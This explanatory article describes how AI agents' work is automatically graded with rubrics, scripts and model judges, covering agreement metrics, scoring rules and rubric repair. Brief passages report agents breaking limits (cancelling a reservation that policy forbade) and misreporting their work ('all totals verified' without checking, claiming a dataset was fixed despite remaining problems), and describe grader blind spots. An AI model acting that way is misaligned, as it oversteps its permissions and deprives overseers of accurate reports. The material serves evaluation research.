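# Automated grading of AI agents' work with rubrics, scripts and screenshots: how it works and where it fails

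## What is being graded, and what would a correct grade be?

Automated grading of AI agents' work uses software instead of human examiners to decide how well an AI system has done a job. An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a code editor. Its *deliverable* is the finished product it hands over, such as a workbook, a slide deck, a web page, a report or a change to a program. Developers want grades to compare models and notice when a new version does worse than the last. Human grading is slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared deliverables side by side, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

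A *grader* is the script, model, person or combination of these that assigns the verdicts. Judging how good a grader is requires some idea of what a correct grade would be, and for AI agents' work that is less obvious than it sounds.

### A folder of sales records

Suppose a manager asks an agent to turn a folder of sales records into a workbook with a summary sheet, and to build a web page that charts the figures. The folder should hold 36 files, one per month for each of three regions, but it holds 35 because the northern region never sent its August file. The agent works in a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated so that its mistakes can't do harm outside it. The full record of the agent's run is called a *trajectory* and consists of messages, tool calls, tool outputs and screenshots.

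Similarity to a *reference solution*, such as the files an expert was paid to produce for the same job, is a poor measure of whether an agent's work is good. The agent may put months in rows where the expert put them in columns, or draw lines where the expert drew bars, and the manager would be happy with either. A copy of the expert's workbook with one wrong total would be almost identical to it but useless. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) makes the same criticism of the overlap measures long used for text, which reward resemblance to a reference whether or not the user got a correct answer.

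An agent's work can also be right in some ways and wrong in others. The workbook can have the right total and a broken chart. Evaluators therefore usually write a *rubric* for each task, a list of criteria that the grader judges separately. The average task has 71 criteria in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, and between eleven and twelve in *DuMateBench* (2026), another benchmark of agents' office work.

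Three criteria for the sales job show why one kind of evidence will not do:

- **The annual total on the summary sheet equals the sum of the records.** A script can add up the 35 files and compare the result with the cell. It will do so the same way every time, and more reliably than a model reading down a column.
- **A reader can make out the chart.** The page's source code may contain every correct number and label, and the browser may still draw the labels on top of one another. Somebody or something has to look at an image of the rendered page.
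- **The deliverable warns that August is missing for the north.** There are endless ways to write this. A script that searches for the word "missing" would reject "we have not received August" and accept "no data are missing". A model that reads the sentence can tell the difference.

Converting every file to a single format loses some of the information in it. Singh and colleagues point out that text extraction drops charts and formatting, while fixed page images hide the formulas in spreadsheet cells and can cut off wide sheets. The judges in *DuMateBench* therefore receive extracted text, spreadsheet formulas, rendered pages or video frames, depending on the file type.

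Another source is the agent's own account of what it did, which is unreliable. An agent that writes "all totals verified" may have verified nothing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent can announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a grading prompt for Excel work, printed in *DUET* (2026), classes the agent's closing summary as "a *claim*, not evidence". The trajectory is still worth reading, mostly for what the agent did and the problems it admitted along the way. The *DUET* prompt tells the grader to check the run log for such admissions, including approximated data or a known bug.

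### From unit tests to graders with tools

Researchers who evaluated code-writing models ran into the answer-key problem early. Many scored a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued against this because a vast number of programs behave identically while looking different. They found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. Following earlier work on code translation, they used unit tests, which are small programs that run the generated code and compare its results with expected values. Their set had 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and they ran the untrusted code in a sandbox.

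Tests can't grade a conversational answer because it contains nothing to execute. For open-ended text, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, argued for using a *model judge*, a language model that reads the work and returns a verdict. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But in a small test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, which fell to 3 of 20 when it was given a reference answer. Today's models are far stronger, but the evidence a judge is given still matters a great deal.

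In 2024 and 2025, researchers added judges that look at images, and then *agentic graders*. These are model judges that can use tools to open files, run code and take screenshots before deciding on a grade. In the same years, domain experts began writing detailed rubrics for individual tasks, as in PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate AI research.

Singh and colleagues' grader, from November 2026, combines these pieces. It starts in a fresh sandbox containing only the agent's files and final message. It has a command line and an image viewer but no internet access. For every criterion, it returns a verdict, a justification and the files it relied on. It can grade without the input files because each criterion states the expected value or property, so it does not have to redo the task. For the sales job, a rubric in this style would state the total as a number, because "The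 total is correct" would give the grader nothing to check against.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

Evaluators test a grader by comparing its verdicts with *gold labels*, which are verdicts they treat as correct, normally because human experts agreed on them. A grader gives a *false pass* when it marks a criterion as met but the work does not meet it, for example by approving a total that leaves out a region. It gives a *false fail* when it marks a criterion as not met but the work does meet it, for example by rejecting the August caveat because its wording differs from the rubric's.

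The simplest summary is raw accuracy, or agreement, which is the share of verdicts that match the gold labels. It can make a grader look much better than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents' work on jobs like the sales workbook meets 90 of 100 criteria according to the gold labels. One grader passes everything without opening a file. Another inspects the files and gets nine in ten verdicts right, both where the work meets the criterion and where it does not. Both graders have an accuracy of 90%.

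| | Passes everything | Inspects the files |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes (out of 90) | 90 | 81 |
| False fails | 0 | 9 |
| Correct fails (out of 10) | 0 | 9 |
| False passes | 10 | 1 |
| Raw accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Unlike raw accuracy, *balanced accuracy* can distinguish between these two. It averages the grader's accuracy on work that meets a criterion and its accuracy on work that does not. The grader that passes everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

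*Cohen's kappa* reaches a similar verdict by another route. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The first grader passes 100% of criteria and the gold labels pass 90%, so chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is zero. The second grader passes 82% of criteria, so chance agreement is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or 0.59.

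Counts this lopsided are realistic. When Singh and colleagues ran their grader over one strong model's work on the public GDPval tasks, it marked about 88% of the criteria, by weight, as met. If those verdicts were right, a grader that passed every criterion without opening a file would have scored 88%. For their study testing the grader, they removed some of the redundant passing checks, so that experts failed about a third of the rest. Agreement was 96.2%, against 57.6% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.91. Correcting for chance also lowers the figure for human reviewers. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.75.

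*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows how raw accuracy can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. The paper compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, about 8% of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%, but the second raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses. The second therefore had higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%).

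They are also wary of kappa, which can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well. For example, if the second grader in the table is right nine times in ten whether or not a criterion is met, its kappa is 0.80 when half the criteria are met but 0.14 when 99 in 100 are. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate.

Balanced accuracy has weaknesses too. When only ten criteria in the sample are unmet, changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by five percentage points. Balanced accuracy also hides the direction of error, since a grader that passes a fifth of the bad work and one that fails a fifth of the good work can both score 90%. Separate rates for false passes and false fails are more informative, as long as the denominator is clear. In Singh and colleagues' study, false passes made up 2.4% of all criteria but 7.1% of the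 criteria that experts had failed.

### Repeatable, agreed, and still wrong

All these measures assume that the gold label is correct. A grade can go wrong in three separate ways: the grader may give different verdicts on the same work, its verdict may differ from the experts', or the verdict may not address what the user cares about, even when the experts agree with it.

Repeatability is a poor stand-in for the other two, though people tend to treat it as one. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran customer-service agents through 2,160 airline and retail conversations. In one of them, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the model judge passes it. The benchmark's check, which compares the final database with the expected one, fails it. Over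 the whole set, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the database check only 56.2% of the time. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that two small, older models gave identical scores on three readings over 92% of the time, but their scores correlated only weakly with human ratings.

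A judge can also be both consistent and in close agreement with experts. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of one judge differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions, and each run differed from human verdicts on roughly 3.5%. Finding the second figure required the human verdicts, because it can't be inferred from the first.

Construct validity is whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, which here means whether a verdict reflects what the user cares about. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but measures nothing. The paper tested seven model judges on edited scientific claims. When an edit changed only the surface of a claim, the judges kept their verdict about 94% of the time. When it changed whether the claim went beyond its evidence, they changed their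 verdict only about 32% of the time. The claims were single sentences, so the figures do not carry over to workbooks, but the judges' stability clearly did not make them sensitive to the changes that mattered.

Using a better model as the judge does not help if the judge is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count the falsehoods agents asserted. Its judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges, scored in the same way, made the same error.

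Scripts are no more reliable. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

Expert agreement does not show that a rubric has the right criteria either. The experts in Singh and colleagues' study were unanimous on 99.7% of criteria, which the researchers attributed to rubrics made of objective, factual checks. That is a good reason to trust the gold labels as answers to those criteria. But suppose the person who wrote the sales rubric took "sales" to mean gross sales, and the manager needed the figure after refunds. The manager would get the wrong number, even though the script would confirm the gross total on every run and any accountant would agree that it matched the rubric.

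## How does finished work become a score?

A grading run begins when the agent stops working. In the sales job, the agent has left behind a workbook, a web page, a closing message and perhaps some scratch scripts. To turn these into a score, evaluators freeze the output, render or recalculate it, run any executable checks, give the evidence to a judge, collect a verdict on each criterion and combine the verdicts. They make choices at every step, and the same nearly complete work can score 82% or zero depending only on how they combine the verdicts.

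### From files to verdicts

Graders freeze the output to settle what counts as the agent's work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. Before grading, it copied each submission to a fresh machine and ran the agent's reproduction script there. This let the judge distinguish results the code had just produced from numbers the agent had written into a file earlier.

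Some agents reach a time or turn limit before they finish. In MKA, Singh and colleagues stop an agent after 250 turns or eight hours and grade whatever it has produced by then, so a slow agent loses marks. In *sudo L7*, a software-engineering benchmark from the company Surge AI, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) discard any attempt that reaches their five-hour limit and run it again.

The way a grader reads a file can cause grading errors. A spreadsheet file normally stores each formula with its last computed value. Agents often build workbooks with Python scripts, which may write the formula but leave the value empty. Excel computes the value when someone opens the file, but a grader that reads only stored values may mark correct work as wrong. The grading prompt in MKA warns about this and tells the grader to read the formula or do the calculation itself.

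Page images can cut off a wide sheet, so the same prompt also requires a plain-text export of each sheet with its exact values. Word documents don't store a reliable page count, and LibreOffice, the free office program that the grader uses, can spread the same text over slightly more pages than Microsoft Word does. Under the prompt, a document that is one page over a limit is therefore a borderline pass.

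Evaluators then run any scripts that come with the task. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses only scripts to grade the 10 of its 100 everyday assistant tasks whose output a program can verify, and uses a model judge for the other 90. Heiner and colleagues instead pass the scripts' output to a judge.

An agentic grader has tools and can open more files as it works. PaperBench's judge had no tools, so the surrounding software selected the files it saw for each criterion. The judge received the source code but not the results when deciding whether the agent had implemented a method correctly. To decide whether a result matched the paper, it received the results and the run log but not the source code. If the files were too long to fit, the judge ranked their names by relevance and received at most the top ten, so it could miss a decisive file with an uninformative name.

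PaperBench's judge also graded each criterion separately, which took about 50 million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for a single submission. ShellBench's judge can act as an agent to inspect the work, and it grades one criterion per turn. It doesn't see the reference answer, but each criterion comes with a written condition for passing. The MKA grader returns all its verdicts at the end of one session, so it doesn't have to render the same workbook dozens of times, but one misreading could affect several verdicts.

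Each verdict should come with something a person can check. In MKA, the grader has to write its justification before it decides whether the work meets the criterion. The grader in sudo L7 cites files, command output or moments in the transcript.

### Grading where the agent worked

The 60 tasks in sudo L7 have 1,287 criteria. Senior engineers wrote the tasks, mostly around private production codebases, and the requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster." The right response may be a patch, a review, a plan, or an explanation of why the obvious change would make things worse. In one task, the agent is asked to fix a typo in a configuration file for cloud servers. The edit is trivial, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, which spreads traffic across the servers. The agent is graded on whether it noticed this risk and pointed it out before anyone deployed the change.

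When the agent finishes, a program in the container where the agent worked records the transcript and every change to the code. For 44 of the tasks, the program also runs automatic checks. These are mostly the codebase's existing tests, plus some programs that look for likely mistakes in the code and some tests the agent never sees. The program flags failures that were there before the agent started.

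The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, then reads the transcript and inspects and runs the code. In 17 tasks it can also load the application in a browser and take screenshots. It receives notes from the task's author, with facts about the codebase and the lines where they can be found, and nearly every criterion has its own instructions.

Heiner and colleagues keep the real criteria private but give an invented example. A user wants the system to report success to business partners even when it has failed to process their automatic messages, so that the partners stop resending them. The criterion requires the agent to ensure that no failed message is lost or warn the user that some could be. The grader receives a list of several acceptable designs and instructions to judge the outcome rather than the method. It returns "pass", "partial" or "fail" for each criterion.

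The grader can start the application and try it in the agent's container because the application, its database and its supporting software are already in place. But the agent controlled that container and could have tampered with it, so the benchmark has protections. The grader could also pass work that runs only in that container, for example because the agent installed a package without recording that the application needs it. Running the work on a fresh machine, as PaperBench does, would expose that mistake.

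Heiner and colleagues treat test output as evidence, never as the score, because a hidden test suite would require every solution to follow one design, and these tasks allow many. Tests can also pass when the work is misguided. In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and the agent had come across the code for it. The rubric checks whether the agent pointed this out. However, a judge that is free to interpret test results can also excuse a real failure.

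The transcript lets the grader compare what the agent said with what it did. A grader that saw only the finished code couldn't tell whether the agent had run the checks it described. Of the 90 criteria about truthful reporting, 66 are serious enough that failing any one of them fails the attempt.

The grader's input doesn't include how serious each criterion is. Software applies the severities afterwards, so the evaluators can score the stored verdicts under a new rule without grading the work again. Leaving them out of the input also prevents the grader from changing a verdict because the whole attempt depends on it, but it means the grader can't take extra care over the criteria that matter most.

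### Grading only what the agent delivered

The MKA grader gets much less information. It runs in a fresh container with the original request, the rubric, and the agent's files and final message, but without the transcript or the input files. Each task gives the agent between 2 and 45 input files, such as building plans, circuit diagrams, scans and maps. The benchmark has 14,284 criteria in all.

The grader looks at rendered pages and runs code to query the files' contents. For the sales workbook, an image of the summary sheet shows whether the total is visible and the columns are readable, but the grader needs a query to tell whether the total is a formula or a number the agent typed in.

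The fresh container keeps out anything the agent installed or left running, and the grader judges roughly what a client would receive. But without the transcript, the grader cannot distinguish a figure the agent checked from a lucky guess. Because the container is offline, a sales page that fetched its charting software from the web would have no chart in the grader's screenshot, though the manager would see one. Singh and colleagues found some false fails that occurred because the grader had read the code of an interactive page without running it.

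Leaving out the input files makes grading cheaper, but the grader then has to rely on the values in the rubric. If the rubric's author had added up the 35 sales files wrongly, the grader would fail every correct workbook and have no records to check the total against. Singh and colleagues reduce this risk by having a second expert review each task. The task's author also writes a justification for nearly every criterion, citing the source of the expected answer in the inputs. In their agreement study, the human experts saw the inputs and still reached almost the same verdicts as the grader, which suggests that the rubrics contained what the grader needed.

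The MKA prompt also shows the grader each criterion's weight, which sudo L7 would hide. Singh and colleagues do not report whether seeing the weights affects the grader's verdicts.

### Four rules for adding up verdicts

Suppose two agents attempt the sales job. One delivers a page with overlapping chart labels and types the workbook's totals as plain numbers. The other does everything else well but never mentions that the north's August data is missing. The rubric below is invented. Its weights run from 1 to 5, as in MKA, and its severities use the four levels in sudo L7. Of these, "crux" marks the point of the task and "critical" marks a failure that makes the whole work unacceptable.

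| Criterion | Weight | Severity | Cluttered chart | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook: the annual total equals the sum of the records | 5 | crux | met | met |
| Workbook: each region has a subtotal | 3 | major | met | met |
| Workbook: totals are formulas | 2 | minor | not met | met |
| Page: charted figures match the workbook | 4 | critical | met | met |
| Page: a reader can make out the chart | 3 | major | not met | met |
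| Page: the chart has a title | 1 | minor | met | met |
| Warning: August is missing for the north | 4 | critical | met | not met |

MKA uses a *weighted satisfaction rate*, the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria the work meets:

score = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weight

Each criterion gets a verdict of 1 if the work meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The weights in the table add up to 22 points. The attempt with the cluttered chart loses 5 points and scores 17/22, or 77%. The attempt without the warning loses 4 points and scores 18/22, or 82%. A benchmark's overall score is the average over its tasks.

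PaperBench arranged its criteria in a tree. The judge graded only the leaves, the most specific requirements, as 1 or 0. Each branch then took the weighted average of whatever was directly beneath it, and so on up to the top:

score of a branch = Σ (weight of child × score of child) / Σ weight of children

The sales rubric could instead have three branches, with a weight of 2 for the workbook and 1 each for the page and the warning. The attempt with the cluttered chart then scores 8/10 on the workbook, 5/8 on the page and 1 on the warning, for a total of (2 × 0.8 + 0.625 + 1) / 4, or 81%. The attempt without the warning scores 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 75%. This reverses the two attempts' order from the flat list, although no verdict has changed. The warning carried 4/22 of the weight, or 18%, in the flat list, but it carries 25% as the only leaf on its branch.

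The tree keeps many routine checks from outweighing a few important ones. One PaperBench rubric had 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 checked whether a piece of code had run and only 22 checked whether the results matched the paper. In a flat list with equal weights, those 22 would have made up about 1% of the score. In a tree, their share depends on the weights of the branches above them.

*All-or-nothing scoring* multiplies the verdicts instead of averaging them:

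score = verdict 1 × verdict 2 × … × verdict n

A single zero makes the product zero, but the benchmarks differ in which criteria they include in the product. ShellBench includes all of them, so both sales attempts fail. In sudo L7, only the crux and critical criteria count, so the attempt with the cluttered chart passes and the one without the warning fails.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark, combines the two approaches. It gives a weighted score, but the score is zero if the work fails any criterion the rubric marks as blocking. The table below treats the crux and critical criteria as blocking.

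| Scoring rule | Cluttered chart | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted satisfaction rate (MKA) | 77% | 82% |
| Weighted tree (PaperBench) | 81% | 75% |
| Weighted score with blocking criteria (FrontierCode 2.0) | 77% | 0% |
| All crux and critical criteria (sudo L7) | pass | fail |
| Every criterion (ShellBench) | fail | fail |

Doubtful verdicts need a rule as well. Suppose the second agent had written "totals reflect the files available", which hints at a gap without naming it. The MKA grader has to choose between met and not met, so the score is either 100% or 82%. The sudo L7 grader could return "partial", which counts as a miss. In ShellBench, if the judge finds a criterion ambiguous and no other criterion fails, the run is *unresolved*, and Koc and colleagues count it as not passing. This happened in only 11 of their 84,600 attempts, so it hardly affects the totals.

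Evaluators can also change a score by leaving out easy criteria. Singh and colleagues had four earlier models attempt the tasks, then excluded from their headline score the criteria that all four met in at least two of three runs. Based on the same verdicts, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 73.3% on all the criteria and 56.6% on the harder ones.

When agents attempt a task more than once, graders must also choose how to combine the results. Koc and colleagues ran every task three times in each setting. On average, agents passed 42.9% of single attempts, at least one of three attempts in 59.9% of cases, and all three in 26.5%. The last figure matters most to someone who wants an assistant to get the same job right every week.

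### Should one failure sink the whole task?

Singh and colleagues do not report how often an agent meets every criterion because they consider that rate brittle and highly variable. One missed formatting check or mistaken verdict would give excellent work a score of zero, and even small error rates add up over the more than 70 criteria in a typical task.

Heiner and colleagues want a rule that is "strict on purpose". They argue that one confident claim the work does not support should fail an otherwise strong attempt, much as an overstatement in a colleague's report makes a reviewer doubt the rest. In one task, a user asked for trustworthy fraud labels in a dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report opened with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" despite known problems that remained. Under a weighted average, it might have lost a few points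 for that sentence.

An average MKA task has a total weight of about 187, so a criterion with the maximum weight of 5 accounts for less than 3% of the score. A mistake that makes the deliverable useless may lower the score by little more than that, unless it also causes other criteria to fail, as it often will. Experts marked 29.5% of the MKA criteria as depending on earlier ones, but the scoring formula doesn't account for those links. An agent that misreads a length on a building plan can therefore lose marks for the length and again for every cost calculated from it.

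Strict scoring also prevents good work from offsetting a safety failure. More than half of ShellBench's rubric criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a message. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 failed a safety criterion. Averaging the criteria would have given most of the marks to an assistant that wrote an otherwise perfect email but disclosed someone's medical appointment.

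The two camps are closer than they seem, because their rules cover very different numbers of criteria. An attempt at a sudo L7 task has to pass about six criteria on average, and the median ShellBench rubric has seven or eight. The average MKA task has 71, and if an attempt had to pass them all, an error in a chart title would fail it just as a wrong answer would. MKA labels each criterion as a primary or secondary objective. Its own formula doesn't use those labels, but others could use them to compute a stricter score.

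Even a short list of criteria can produce a misleading score if one criterion is much less important than the others. A ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant for four people, two of whom have allergies, and to name the exact files behind its decision on budget and timing. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an attempt must meet all nine criteria to pass. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) passed. Another 518 failed solely because they did not name all the required files. With partial credit and equal weights, each of those 518 would score 8/9, and the average for the task would be at least 80% even if every other failed attempt scored zero.

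## What makes a rubric measure the right thing?

The criteria have to be right before the accuracy of the grader matters. A more accurate grader would still have failed the ShellBench attempts that chose the right restaurant without naming every file, and a scoring rule can only combine the verdicts it receives.

### Writing a criterion

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires each criterion to be atomic, self-contained and separate from the others. An atomic criterion checks one requirement that a grader can judge on its own. "The workbook has the right total and a readable chart" is not atomic, and it is unclear whether a workbook with only one of the two should pass. Overlapping criteria reward or punish the same property twice.

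A self-contained criterion gives the grader every fact it needs, such as the expected total in the sales job. Models often omit such values when they write criteria. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which compares generated rubrics with experts' rubrics for financial research, reports that simpler generators named most of the experts' criteria without the expected values. Its own method matched both criterion and value for 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria, depending on the benchmark.

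A numerical criterion also needs a tolerance. The average sales file, of the 35, holds about 3% of the year's sales, so a 1% tolerance would catch an agent that skipped a typical file but could miss one that skipped a small file. For a plain sum, the rubric's author might allow only for rounding.

Users don't state every requirement. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each of 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers, and told them to include what the request implies. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks. The August warning in the sales job is also an implied requirement, since the manager never asked for it.

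Rubric authors can attach notes for the grader on how to apply a criterion. In *SkillForgeBench*, each criterion comes with a description of what to look for and what failure looks like, examples of good evidence, and a list of likely false passes. For the August criterion, the author could note that any wording counts if it names the region and the month, but that a general remark about incomplete data does not. The agent that wrote "totals reflect the files available" would then fail the criterion.

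*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such wording matters. Its benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria. Three commercial research agents answered every question, and the researchers used macro F1 to score how well three model judges agreed with labels from nine human annotators. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across verdicts.

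Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04. Having a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by 0.15 to 0.22. The researchers suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning.

### Penalties and partial credit

Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark something mandatory, or an error bad enough to ruin the answer. Negative weights apply when the grader finds the error:

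score = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ positive weights

Suppose the sales rubric from the previous section gains the criterion "The agent states that the records are complete," with a weight of −4. An agent that never mentions August still scores 18/22, or 82%. An agent that writes "all 36 files are included" scores (18 − 4)/22, or 64%. A rubric that only listed things to include would give both agents the same score. The new criterion overlaps with the warning criterion, which the second agent also fails, so the rubric's author has to decide whether the false statement should lose the agent eight points in all.

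Criteria about errors can also confuse a grader, because "met" may mean that the agent made the error. *SkillForgeBench* labels such a criterion as a failure the agent should avoid and passes it only when the failure is absent. Under Sharma and colleagues' formula, the grader marks the criterion as satisfied when the error is present, and a negative weight lowers the score. Either convention works, but a grader that mixes them up will return the opposite of the correct verdict.

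Sharma and colleagues also compared two-level verdicts with three-level ones, in which "partially satisfied" earns half the weight. Judges agreed with humans much better on two levels, with a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against 0.53 to 0.57. Part of that gap is due to chance, because a judge guessing between two equally common verdicts is right half the time, but only a third of the time with three. Even so, the middle verdict added little in this test, since the three agents ranked in the same order either way.

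Other benchmarks keep more levels and define each one. *DuMateBench* scores criteria from 0 to 4, with a written description of every level. Its judge can also answer "cannot assess" when the deliverable lacks enough evidence. That option would suit the sales page whose chart failed to load in an offline container, because a "not met" score would penalize the agent for the grader's lack of an internet connection.

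### Four defects

A rubric can follow all this advice and still measure the wrong thing. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, defines four defects by what happens when a grader applies a rubric to several attempts at one task. The table below shows invented grading results for three attempts at the sales job, all of which include the right total and the August warning.

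| Criterion | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months run down the first column | met | not met | not met | unfair |
| (No criterion covers how the chart shows the north's August) | gap | zero | gap | incomplete |
| The chart has a title | met | met | met | non-discriminating |
| The summary sheet looks professional | met, then not met | met | not met, then met | uncheckable |

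An *unfair* criterion fails work that does what the user wanted. The manager never said where the months should go, so B and C lose marks for a layout as good as A's. A criterion is also unfair if it requires something impossible, such as the north's actual sales for August. A high failure rate can suggest that a criterion is unfair but doesn't prove it, because the criterion may just be hard to meet. RubricCraft therefore examines the evidence behind each failing verdict to determine whether the work or the criterion is at fault.

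A rubric is *incomplete* if it has no criterion for an important difference between the attempts. B's chart drops to zero in August where the other two leave a gap, so a manager who glanced at it would wrongly think the northern region had sold nothing that month. The seven-line rubric from the previous section would not catch this, because the annual total is the same either way and the chart matches B's workbook, which also contains a zero.

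A *non-discriminating* criterion gets the same verdict on every attempt. It takes up grading time and makes the rubric look more thorough than it is. Hasanbeig and colleagues treat this as a warning sign but do not delete such criteria automatically. If all three agents left the original sales records untouched, a criterion requiring that would not distinguish between them, but the manager would still want to keep it in case a future agent overwrites the records.

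A criterion is *uncheckable* when the grader has no evidence that could settle the verdict. The wording may be too vague, as with "professional", so the verdict changes on a second reading. The grader may also lack access to the evidence. "The agent checked each total before finishing" is clear, but the MKA grader could not judge it because it is never shown the trajectory. RubricCraft looks for this defect by grading the same work repeatedly and paraphrasing the question.

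Reading the rubric alone would not reliably reveal these problems. Someone who pictures the months running down the page will find the first criterion reasonable until they see a good workbook with the months running across. A rubric writer is unlikely to think of a rule about zeros and gaps before seeing a chart with a zero. Hasanbeig and colleagues compare the method to differential testing in software, where engineers run several programs written to the same specification and investigate any differences in their results.

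This works only if the attempts differ. Three excellent workbooks from the same model would pass nearly every criterion and reveal almost nothing, and three terrible ones would reveal little more.

### The repair loop

RubricCraft turns the idea into a loop with four stages:

1. **Solve.** Agents attempt the task under varied conditions, such as different model families and different amounts of reasoning.
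2. **Grade.** A grader applies every criterion to every attempt and records the evidence for each verdict.
3. **Analyse.** Another agent looks for the four defects and estimates how much each one changes the score.
4. **Repair.** A fourth agent rewrites the unfair criterion, adds the missing one, merges or removes redundant ones, and replaces those that no evidence can settle.

For the sales job, the repair might add the criterion "The chart does not show missing data as zero." The grader then applies the new rubric to the attempts. If it reuses the old attempts, any change in a score comes from the rubric or the grader's inconsistency, because the work is the same. The total number of points stays fixed, so an added criterion changes what the score measures without changing its scale.

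The loop stops when a majority of attempts reveal no serious fault and any remaining defect would change the grade by less than a set amount. The main experiment set this at 0.8 on a four-point scale, which is fairly generous. About 80% of the first drafts passed without repair, and 99% passed within two rounds. The accepted rubric is then frozen, so it is written only once per task, using an average of 14 model requests and 575,000 tokens.

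### RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the rubrics on SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of business spreadsheet tasks with reference workbooks. The median task has 142 cells to get right and 6,374 others to leave unchanged. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, each attempted 259 tasks, producing 777 workbooks.

The baseline was a prompt-only rubric, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote after reading the task and the starting workbook, with no advice on rubric writing. The same model wrote the RubricCraft rubrics. It also judged the workbooks with both kinds of rubric, using the same tools and instructions. It graded each workbook from 0 to 4, where 3.5 or more was a pass and less than 3 was a fail.

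The benchmark also has its own checking script, which compares cells with the reference workbook. In this experiment, the script passed a workbook only if every target cell matched and at least 99.8% of the other cells were unchanged. The researchers called a workbook wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched, and near-complete if at least 95% did.

| Error | RubricCraft rubric | Prompt-only rubric | Cell comparator |
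|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a wrong workbook (312 cases) | 29.5% | 42.6% | 0%, by construction |
| Fails a workbook the comparator passes (190) | 0% | 2.6% | 0%, by construction |
| Fails a near-complete workbook (331) | 2.4% | 6.6% | 42.6% |
| Fails a workbook that differs only in cells the task did not ask to change (37) | 2.7% | 8.1% | 100% |

The RubricCraft rubrics passed fewer wrong workbooks without grading good ones more harshly, but they still passed three in ten wrong workbooks, which is a lot. Requiring a perfect grade cut false passes to 9.0%, compared with 12.8% for the prompt-only rubric, but then only 63% of near-complete workbooks passed.

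The comparator's failing grades are harder to interpret. It failed 141 near-complete workbooks, and 104 of them had at least one target cell that did not match the reference. Some of those 104 must have contained real mistakes, and one wrong cell in a financial model can matter a great deal. The cases that are easier to interpret are among the other 37, where everything the task asked for was right.

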